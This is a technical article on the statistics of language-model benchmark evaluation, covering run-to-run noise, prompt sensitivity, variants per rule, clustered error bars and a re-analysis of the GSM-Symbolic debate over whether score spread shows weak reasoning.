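Several studies have measured parts of this split. *ReasonBENCH* runs each configuration 30 times but has no variants, so it can only compare variation between questions with variation between runs. It attributes 75.2% of the variance in individual results to known factors when the prompting strategy varies, and 73.3% when the model varies. These factors include the benchmark, the difficulty of the question and how well a particular system suits it. "Repeat effects" account for 1.2% and 0.6%, respectively.

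Those small figures measure only repeat effects, which are shifts in the average of a whole run, as when the seventh run goes better than the others. If a system solves question 12 but not question 40 in one run, and the reverse in the next, the average stays the same. Such changes most likely end up in the unexplained remainder, which is 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. About a quarter is therefore a better estimate of the total run-to-run noise than about one percent.

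Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a similar share for programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, so differences between runs account for about 26% of the variance. On average across the models, 79.7% of problems passed in all five runs or failed in all five. The agreement with *ReasonBENCH* is partly a coincidence, because its total variance also includes differences between benchmarks and systems.

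The share of noise also depends on the temperature. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, most of the variance in the difference between two models' results came from differences between questions, and at 0.8 most came from differences between repeated answers to the same question. The total variance hardly changed. For a single model, the total is m(1 − m), where m is accuracy, so it can change only if accuracy does.

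Romanou and colleagues altered questions from well-known benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added text and paraphrases, keeping the correct answer the same, and tested models released up to 2025. Changes in correctness between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the total variance for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Damaged questions are unlikely to explain this, because a check of 2,400 examples with the changes most likely to alter the meaning found only five that had lost essential information.

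These shares are upper limits on the effect of the wording, because each version was run only once and run-to-run noise counts as sensitivity to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this. The limit is probably close to the true effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, but we can't tell how close without repeated runs.

The same problem arises for scores that are not simply right or wrong. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated samples from the same model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance. An evaluator who takes one sample per prompt would attribute some of this variance to the prompts.

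A model can also have a larger share of its variance within questions than another model, but a smaller amount. Suppose one model has p = 0.98 on every question. Its variance is 0.0196, and 100% of it lies within questions. Another has p = 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Its variance within questions is 0.09, more than four times as large, but this is 36% of its total variance because p differs so much between questions.

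Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt explain more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these tests, so sensitivity to wording is now the main difference between them. Guessing could produce the same pattern on GPQA. A model that guesses among four options has a probability p near 0.25 of answering each question correctly, so there is little variance between questions and a large share within them.

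### Why not divide the spread by the mean?

Some evaluators divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the *coefficient of variation*. This exaggerates instability when mean accuracy is near zero. The coefficient is useful for quantities such as weights or prices, where a difference of one unit matters less when the values are large.

Take 100 families that are all equally hard for the model:

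| Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across sets | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 points | 3% |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 30% |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 99% |

The model with 1% accuracy has the steadiest scores in the table but by far the worst coefficient. If its accuracy fell to zero, the coefficient would be 0/0, which is undefined. Programs often avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the mean, which makes the coefficient zero. A model that solves no questions would then appear perfectly stable, even though one that solves 1% appears extremely unstable.

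The coefficient also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If a model has 90% accuracy and a 10% error rate, and both rates vary by 3.0 points across sets, the coefficient is 3% for accuracy but 30% for error rate, even though both rates describe the same answers.

*ReasonBENCH* shows this effect in real results. It compares a relative error, which divides each run's distance from the mean by that mean, with a variance that is not divided by the mean. When the mean score was below 0.05, the relative error was about 95 times the variance for models and 112 times for strategies. For higher scores, the ratio was between about 0.9 and 3.3. The exact ratios mean little because they compare a distance with a squared distance, but they are much larger when the mean is near zero. Reporting the mean and the standard deviation in percentage points avoids this inflation.

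### Does robustness simply follow accuracy?

Since p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, more accurate models should usually look more stable. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) go further in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, arguing that robustness comes mainly from competence at the task and much less from the model itself, so researchers may need to spend less effort measuring and improving it separately.

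One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (none, replaced spaces or added random text) and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

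Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that is right in every configuration must also always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to rule out this explanation with a random baseline, which is the chance that all 24 answers would agree if each were right with a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models' robustness was between 81% and 94%.

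The baseline is too easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. At 90% accuracy, the baseline is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. The table below applies the 24-configuration test to the three earlier models with 90% accuracy, using questions instead of families.

| Success rates on 100 questions | Expected share right in all 24 configurations |
|---|---|
| all at 0.9 | 8% |
| 80 at 1 and 20 at 0.5 | 80% |
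| 90 at 1 and 10 at 0 | 90% |

The second model beats the baseline tenfold, even though it is as unstable as possible on 20 questions. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are harder for the model than others, but not that the model is robust on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

The 92.4% also comes mostly from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, but the nine models often scored close together on the same dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they all scored between 88% and 94%. Models can differ greatly on any one dataset even when the trend across datasets is strong.

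Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report such a difference. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. With 100 questions each, a gap of 22 points is more than three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if this were the only pair considered. But they picked it out as a notable exception, which makes chance harder to dismiss.

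But the gap probably overstates the difference in stability. Suppose both models are 94% accurate, are right whenever all 24 answers agree, and spread their errors evenly over the remaining questions. The larger model would err 27% of the time on 22 questions, and the smaller one 14% of the time on 44. The average variance within questions would be about 0.044 for the larger model and 0.052 for the smaller. The strict test turns this modest difference into a large one because a single different answer in 24 fails a question.

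Other results support only a weaker version of the claim. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most damaging change of each kind lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 2.6 points and that of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 11.5 points, as expected if robustness followed accuracy. But GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1 points, more than the 3.6 points lost by the less accurate Qwen3-32B. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing raised its accuracy but reduced its loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Measured or Real?* also reports that accurate models can still be unstable across prompts.

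The trend also cannot continue to very low accuracy if robustness means low variance in right and wrong results, because p(1 − p) is again close to zero for models that fail almost every question. The lowest accuracy in the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues was 34%, so its data provide little evidence about such models.

Accuracy can replace a measurement of stability only when it is very high. At 97%, the average on IMDB, the variance within questions cannot exceed 0.03. At 76%, the average on MMLU, that variance can be anywhere from zero to 0.18, depending on whether the model fails the same questions every time or different ones.

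## How many variants and how many rules are enough?

The number of variants an evaluator needs depends on what they want to learn. Five are too few to show that a model has mastered a particular rule, because even a perfect result is compatible with a family accuracy of 55%. A few variants per rule are enough to estimate average accuracy over a type of problem, and the number of rules then limits the precision.

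### What a few variants reveal about one rule

Suppose a model solves 80% of the fog variants. In a test of three randomly drawn variants, it gets all three right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. So 52% of such tests show zero variance, although the true variance is 0.16. The same calculation for other cases gives the chance of seeing zero variance:

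| Family accuracy p | 3 variants | 5 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |

This matters most when an evaluator looks through many families for the ones a model has mastered. If a model solves 80% of the variants in each of 100 families, it will get all five tested variants right in about 33 of them by luck.

A run of k successes still leaves room for a fairly low family accuracy. The lowest value of p that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/k), which is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

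| Successes in a row | Lower bound on family accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |

Likewise, five failures out of five leave an upper bound of 45% on the model's accuracy, so they don't show that it can never apply the rule.

These bounds assume that the evaluator draws the variants at random from the whole family. Even then, a small sample easily misses a rare weakness. A model that fails the fog problem only when the city is 12 × d miles wide fails one variant in twelve. It would pass 65% of tests with five variants and 8% of tests with 29.

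The usual formula for a 95% interval, the observed accuracy p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/k), is unreliable with so few results. It gives an interval of zero width at 100% for five out of five, and an interval from 45% to 115% for four out of five. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

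They recommend using either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval uses an adjusted formula that always stays between 0 and 100%. For four successes out of five, it gives 38% to 96%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible. After r successes in k attempts, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + r, 1 + k − r) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95%. For four out of five, that is 36% to 96%.

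Small families also distort the variance estimate. With three variants, the sum of squared differences divided by k can only be 0 or 0.22. At p = 0.8 it averages 0.107, a third below the true variance of 0.16. With five variants the average is a fifth too small. Dividing by k − 1 removes this bias, but the estimate for three variants can then only be 0 or 0.33. Since the true variance of right-or-wrong results can never be as high as 0.33, an estimate from a single family is nearly useless. The average over 100 such families is quite good, with a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 0.017. If we divide by k instead, the average stays a third too small however many families we use.

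### Scores that fall as variants are added

A model with p = 0.9 in every family has an expected strict score of 73% with three variants per family, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The model is equally good in all three cases, so strict scores are comparable only when they use the same number of variants. A strict score over ten grids per task, as in *ConceptARC at Scale*, should not be compared with one over three.

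The number of variants can also differ within a benchmark. For their version of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Yao and colleagues turned 25 of the 30 problems into templates and produced 130 questions. That total fits 25 families of five plus the five unchanged problems, so a model apparently needs only one correct answer to get strict credit for each unchanged problem.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a mean accuracy of 87.0% on this test and a strict score of 76.7%. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the strict score would have been between 50% and 56%, depending on how the unchanged problems count. The actual score was much higher because the errors were concentrated in a few problems. Yao and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the strict score, but this reflects only run-to-run noise. For a score of 76.7% on 30 independently chosen problems,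 the standard error is about 7.7 points.

Output agreement, if it means giving the same answer every time, also falls as versions are added. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models multiple-choice questions in their original wording and five paraphrases. On average, the models answered 70% to 85% of the questions consistently, depending on the benchmark. This share fell with each added paraphrase, which Lunardi and colleagues interpret as growing confusion.

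Some of that decline is automatic, because an extra wording can increase the number of distinct answers but never reduce it. A model that gives its usual answer to each wording 95% of the time would be consistent on about 90% of questions with two wordings and 74% with six, even though the 95% rate stays the same. Lunardi and colleagues also added the paraphrases in reverse order and got nearly the same curve, as this explanation predicts.

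### Three seeds and an interval of 17 points

Evaluators often repeat a whole test a few times and report the spread of the total scores. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles in a simulated 3D world, such as guiding a ring along a bent wire. It ran three models with three random seeds each (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Gemini 4 Argon scored 45.8, 52.6 and 48.4 out of 100, which the paper reported as 48.9 ± 1.98.

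The 1.98 is a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the three scores (3.43) divided by √3. Doubling it, the usual shortcut for a 95% interval, gives about 4 points either way, which is too narrow for three scores because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. The t-distribution accounts for this by using a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 2, which widens the interval to about 8.5 points either way, from 40.4 to 57.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation across seeds could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 21.6 points.

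The seeds are enough to support Shi and colleagues' main conclusion that the ranking of the three models stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.4 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.8, and their intervals do not overlap with each other or with Gemini's. The results are much weaker evidence that any one model's score is stable.

The paper also never defines what a seed changes, so it is unclear what kind of stability the spread across seeds measures. Because a program generates the puzzles, a new seed may produce a new puzzle, and the spread would then include differences between variants. If the seed only restarts the model on the same puzzle, the spread is run-to-run noise.

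The scores also cover only four families. Shi and colleagues reran six but dropped two for all three models because some of Claude Opus 5.5's runs on them ended in connection errors or empty responses. This kept the comparison fair, but it removed a maze that no model with a completed run had solved in the main test. GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.8 on the remaining families, well above its 65.0 in the main test, so the results across seeds provide little evidence about stability on the hardest puzzles.

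With so few families, one puzzle can change the result a lot. Gemini 4 Argon solved three of the four puzzles with each of the first two seeds and all four with the third. Its third score was still lower than its second because the scoring also penalises collisions and unnecessary moves.

### Why 480 answers can be worth 276

Models tend to solve or fail variants of the same rule together, so each additional variant adds less information than a question about a new rule. The ConceptARC results in *BDH-CQ* show how to measure this. Each of the 160 tasks had three test grids, and the system could give up to two answers per grid. It solved all three grids in 95 tasks, two in 37, one in 15 and none in 13.

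The intraclass correlation follows from these counts in three steps:

1. The system solved 374 of the 480 grids, so mean accuracy m is 0.779 and m(1 − m) is 0.172.
2. Each task contains three pairs of grids. A fully solved task has three pairs with both grids right, a task with two solved grids has one, and the others have none. Both grids are right in 3 × 95 + 37 = 322 of 480 pairs, or 0.671.
3. If grids from the same task were no more alike than any others, this share would be m² = 0.607. The excess is 0.064, and dividing it by 0.172 gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.37.

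Statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the *design effect*. With k variants per family and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of mean accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. Here the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.74, so the 480 grids give about as much information as 480/1.74 ≈ 276 independent ones. The standard error of mean accuracy rises from 1.9 to 2.5 points.

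Adding more grids per task would help, but 160 tasks with a correlation of 0.37 can never be worth more than about 430 independent grids (160/0.37). The correlation estimate is also specific to this system and these tasks, and the system's training data included ConceptARC.

The paper also breaks the results down into 16 concept areas of ten tasks each, and warns that the areas are too small to rank reliably. The warning is sound for most pairs of areas. For example, the Wilson intervals for 7/10 and 4/10 run from 40% to 89% and from 17% to 69%. The intervals for the best and worst results, 9/10 and 2/10, don't overlap, although the paper says they overlap broadly. The first starts at 59.6% and the second ends at 51.0%.

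### More variants or more rules?

Suppose an evaluator can ask at most 600 questions, the model's accuracy is 80%, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The table shows three ways to divide the questions. The last column gives the lower bound on a family's accuracy when the model solves every variant in it.

| Families | Variants per family | Standard error of mean accuracy | Lower bound for a perfect family |
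|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.6 points | 5% |
| 120 | 5 | 2.8 points | 55% |
| 20 | 30 | 6.4 points | 90% |

The first design gives the best estimate of average accuracy, but it provides almost no information about any particular rule and cannot separate differences between families from differences within them. The last design supports strong conclusions about 20 rules and weak ones about all others. An evaluator who wants a good estimate of the average and strong conclusions about some rules can use two or three variants for most families and 30 or more for a few important rules.

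Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this trade-off on GSM-Symbolic, using its standard templates and two harder sets. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small math model, answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts per variant. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 variants, keeping the mix of difficulty the same but changing the number of templates, and scored each variant on 16 of its 64 attempts.

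| Templates | Variants per template | Standard deviation of test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so 100 variants of ten templates gave only as much information as about 13 independent questions. The 0.74 is not directly comparable with the 0.37 for ConceptARC, because averaging 16 attempts removes most of the run-to-run noise and makes the variants of a template look more alike than single answers would.

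The design effect formula predicts that the standard deviation is 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but Qiu measured a ratio of about 3.5. A test with 100 templates uses a large share of the 250 available, so two such tests overlap and their scores differ less than the formula assumes. When adjusted for this overlap, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.49, compared with 3.52 measured on templates that Qiu had kept out of the estimate.

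Questions from the same source can be much less alike than those from the same template. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the median intraclass correlation within a project was only 0.034. Concentrating 40 tasks in two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, a much smaller loss of precision than for the templates.

Templates may not be independent either. The 250 in Qiu's study come from only 100 original questions, because the harder sets extend the same problems. Qiu first split the templates at random within each difficulty level and found that most of the questions used for the estimate also appeared in the data meant to check it. Splitting by original question removed this overlap and hardly changed the results for average accuracy. But an evaluator who counts all 250 templates as separate rules overstates the range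 of problems the test covers.

These calculations assume that the evaluator wants to generalise to rules outside the test. If the conclusions concern only the tested rules, differences between families add no uncertainty, and more variants are always useful. The standard deviation across parallel sets applies only to this narrower case, because each set uses the same templates. GSM-Symbolic has 50 sets of 100 questions, but with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, those 5,000 questions would provide only as much evidence about new rules as about 196 independent questions.

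The benefit of repeating the same question levels off even sooner. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the success rates of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so repeated attempts are a poor substitute for new rules.

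### Error bars that respect families

The simplest correct way to compute a 95% confidence interval for mean accuracy is to resample whole families of variants. From a test with 100 families, the evaluator draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants in each one drawn. The mean accuracy of this collection is one simulated score. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Resampling individual questions instead would treat variants of the same rule as independent and make the interval too narrow.

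*Clustered standard errors* achieve much the same with a formula. Miller writes it as the ordinary variance plus a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is equivalent to

standard error = √(sum over families of D²) / n,

where n is the total number of questions and D is the number of right answers in a family minus the number expected at the overall mean accuracy. In the ConceptARC example, the expected number is 3 × 0.779 = 2.34, so a fully solved task has D = 0.66 and a completely failed one has D = −2.34. The formula gives 2.5 points, the same as the design effect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides such calculations for tables of individual results.

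Correcting for clustering can nearly double the standard error. Miller reports results for Anthropic models on MGSM, which contains 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages, so the translations of each problem form a family of ten variants. The standard error was 1.62 points when clustered by family, against 0.86 when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent. This implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

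Both methods become unreliable when a test has few families, because they use those families to estimate how much families differ. In Qiu's experiment, nominal 95% intervals from resampling templates contained the score for the full pool 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Intervals that ignored the templates contained it only 51% of the time with ten. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small simulated tests.

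An evaluator with few families can instead use an estimate of the intraclass correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from templates based on 15 other questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage for average accuracy to between 93% and 98%, but coverage for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was only 76% with ten templates.

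### Item-family models

Educational testing faces the same problem when a program generates many exam questions from one template. *Item-family models* give every family an average difficulty and let its questions vary around that average. In a common form,

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the test taker − difficulty of the question,

where the difficulties within a family follow a bell curve with their own mean and variance. If hundreds of students answer the questions, the model can separate a variant that is hard for everyone from one that a particular student happened to miss. A test of five or ten AI models provides much less information for this.

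Bowyer and colleagues use a simpler, related statistical model that works for a single AI model. Family accuracies follow a Beta distribution with mean m and concentration d, where a high d means families are similar. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). For the ConceptARC results, m is 0.78 and the correlation is 0.37, which implies d = 1.7. The model then predicts about 96 tasks with all three grids solved, 33 with two, 19 with one and 12 with none, close to the actual 95, 37, 15 and 13.

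The fitted model also gives a more cautious estimate for each task. After r successes on k variants, the expected family accuracy is (d × m + r)/(d + k):

| Grids solved | Raw accuracy | Estimated family accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 71% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 49% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 28% |

The estimates move towards the overall mean because three results are weak evidence and most tasks are fairly easy for this system. Each estimate is an average over tasks with the same result. Of the 13 tasks with no solved grid, the system may be unable to solve some at all and may have failed others by bad luck. Only testing it on more grids can distinguish these cases.

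### A reproducible score can hide a repeated error

A benchmark with enough questions can give almost the same score every time without showing that the model's reasoning is stable. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new evidence overturns it. A program generates made-up objects and general rules about them, then adds further facts one at a time, with a question after each about whether the conclusion still holds.

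The reproducibility check used 20 sets of easy conversations, generated from different seeds and given to eight models. The intraclass correlation was 0.949. Here it measures the share of variance in the scores that comes from differences between models and types of task, rather than between the 20 sets. It does not measure how similar results are within a family.

A correlation this high is easy to reach when the models differ widely. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 225/(225 + 9) = 0.96. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same noise would give a correlation of 0.5. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect stable properties of the models. That is reasonable for the easy tasks they redrew, but one of those properties may be a tendency to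 repeat the same mistake.

In their main results, for example, GPT-5.1 answered tasks with general rules and exceptions correctly about 97% of the time when new evidence supported a conclusion it had accepted, but only 3.5% of the time when new evidence overturned that conclusion. Every new set with a similar mix of supporting and contrary evidence would reproduce this failure, and the total score would hardly change.

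New seeds also cannot reveal sensitivity to anything that stays the same in every draw, such as the order of the questions. In the standard format, the first question is whether the conclusion holds, and the second is whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it. One of Google's Gemma 4 models was about equally accurate on supporting and contrary evidence in this format. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions, its accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on contrary evidence than on supporting evidence.

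## Did the spread found by GSM-Symbolic show weak reasoning?

The spread alone did not show weak reasoning. Scores on GSM-Symbolic's parallel sets differed no more than chance would produce for models of that accuracy. The spread does show that the models solved many templates only some of the time, but this was partly because some variants contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder without changing the rule.

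GSM-Symbolic, first released in October 2024, is the best-known use of accuracy and spread to judge reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all now old, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave each model eight solved examples and then had it answer 50 variants of each of 100 templates.

### What Mirzadeh and colleagues found

Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best of the 50 parallel sets than on its worst. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the gap was around 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that the scores varied at all, since only names and numbers differed between the sets.

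Most models also did better on the 100 original questions than on the variants. The original score was more than one standard deviation above the average of the variant sets for 20 of the 25 models, and more than one standard deviation below it for one. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals may have been in the models' training text.

GSM-Symbolic then tested new names and new numbers separately. Changing only the names produced less spread than changing only the numbers, and average accuracy stayed closer to the original score. Changing both lowered accuracy further.

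GSM-Symbolic also tested longer and shorter versions of the problems. One standard question gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 per minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, and asks for the cost of a 60-minute call. A harder version adds a third price after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy generally fell with each added clause, and the spread grew.

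Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results, and from a further test with irrelevant clauses, that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. In their conclusion, they wrote more cautiously that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

### How much spread does chance predict?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the spread was unsurprising. They treated each answer as a random draw with the same chance of success. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a 100-question score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 points.

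The observed gaps are smaller than this calculation predicts:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted gap | Observed standard deviation | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 4.4 points | 20 points | 2.9 points | about 12 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1% | 4.1 points | 18 points | 3.0 points | over 12 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.8 points | 17 points | 3.4 points | about 15 points |
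| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 2.2 points | 10 points | 1.9 points | about 7 points |

The prediction is too high because it treats all templates as equally hard for a model. Differences in difficulty reduce the spread, as the variance formula shows. For example, a model that always solves 61 templates, never solves 3, and solves the other 36 half the time has a mean of 79% and a standard deviation of 3.0 points, the same as Gemma2-9B.

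### What the spread does show

If results on different templates are independent, Gemma2-9B's spread also implies that at least 36 of the 100 templates had both right and wrong answers. The number of right answers per set had a variance of about 8.9, and a single template can add at most 0.25 to that.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made a related point in their reply to Ivanova and colleagues. They argue that a solver who understands a question should get every version of it right, so there should be no random draw. They describe a pupil who always solves the ten grade-school questions on a test and never solves the ten high-school ones, much like Model B in the earlier example.

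They therefore measured how often a model that solved a question also solved it with the names changed. The numbers stay the same in this test, so harder arithmetic cannot cause a failure. An ideal reasoner would succeed every time, but Gemma2-9B and other models did not.

A 2026 re-evaluation measured how far models were from this ideal. The researchers reran 20 of the 25 models and counted the templates on which a model got the original and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong. Gemma2-27B-it did this on 56% of templates and Gemma-7B on only 10%.

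These results support Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim that models often solved some variants of a template and failed others, but they don't show why. A model that sets up every calculation correctly but sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong would also have mixed results. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make slips too, but expect very few on grade-school problems.

### Does the spread grow because problems get harder?

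Ivanova and colleagues argue that the spread grows trivially with added clauses because accuracy falls, and variance rises as accuracy falls towards 50%. Falling accuracy explains only part of the growth. The table shows the results for Gemma2-9B-it alongside the highest standard deviation that independent answers to 100 questions would produce at each accuracy.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Observed standard deviation | Highest predicted standard deviation |
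|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | 84.4% | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Standard | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| One clause more | 68.1% | 4.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Two clauses more | 41.8% | 6.0 points | 4.9 points |

The predicted figure rises by about a third from the first row to the last, while the observed spread more than doubles and exceeds the supposed maximum in the last row.

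The most likely explanation is that the harder sets had fewer questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues say all their sets have 100 questions. But Qiu got only 250 templates from the standard collection and the two harder ones combined, and three full collections would contain 300. Mirzadeh and colleagues also kept 50 of the templates with one added clause for a training experiment. With 50 questions per set, the highest predicted standard deviations would be 6.6 and 7.0 points, which are above the observed figures.

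Weaker models show the opposite trend once their accuracy nears zero. Gemma2-2B-it solved 40.1% of the standard variants, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With two added clauses, it solved 4.5%, and its standard deviation fell to 1.9 points.

### Was the drop from the originals real?

Mirzadeh et al. and Ivanova et al. used the same published scores but reached opposite conclusions about the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the variants. Their tests make different assumptions about chance, which affects how to interpret results such as Gemma2-9B's fall from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the variants.

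Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. That average has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the drop from the original score is nearly 19 standard errors. But the original score comes from 100 questions and could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores. By a similar calculation, the drop is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At this accuracy, the test would miss most drops smaller than about 8 points, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that a model had no drop.

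Fisher's test also does not account for the templates that the originals and variants share. If the originals are one more parallel set, we can compare the drop with the standard deviation across sets, which is 3.0 points. The drop would then be about 2.6 standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. This comparison is better than the other two because it accounts for both chance in the original score and the shared templates.

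In the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores on the variants. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 did worse, and Llama3-8B did better.

Two of these four results probably come from errors in the published table. Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B each have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions (which have extra training to follow requests). Three other pairs of models also match exactly. Five such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so someone probably copied the figures from one row to another.

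The 2026 re-evaluation supports this explanation. Gemma-7B's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama3-8B's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6. The researchers suggest that the scores differ from the originals because the model versions changed or the prompts differed slightly. But the largest differences are all in the duplicated rows, so copying is a simpler explanation for those.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models in general did worse on the variants. Because related models are not independent evidence, they used only one model from each of seven groups, running the test once with the largest in each group and once with the smallest. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in the same direction. Chance alone would produce results at least this uneven, in either direction, 4.7%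 of the time for the larger models and 7.8% of the time for the smaller ones.

They call this weak evidence of a general drop. It may be even weaker, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would have done better on them than on the variants.

### The same rule can be harder with larger numbers

The numbers in the original questions seem to have been easier. Ivanova and colleagues examined a template about a child's toys. It gives the number of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, along with the total after a tube of bouncy balls is added, and the solver must find how many balls were in the tube. In the original there are 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and 62 toys in total, so the answer is 14. The template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce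 the original question, and its variants usually need longer additions and subtractions.

To find out how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues asked two models to add pairs of numbers and fitted a formula to the results. For Phi-3.5-mini it is

log-odds of a right answer = 3.95 − 0.257 × digits − 0.023 × carries,

where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and "digits" counts the digits in both numbers. For 47 + 62, the formula predicts an error 5.2% of the time. For 147 + 562, which also has one carry, it predicts 8.4%. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the corresponding figures are 0.4% and 1.0%. More carries also made errors more likely for Llama, but had no clear effect for Phi.

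They then compared the toy template with a version that had smaller numbers, closer to the original. The predicted chance that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right rose from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama, the difference was only 0.8 points.

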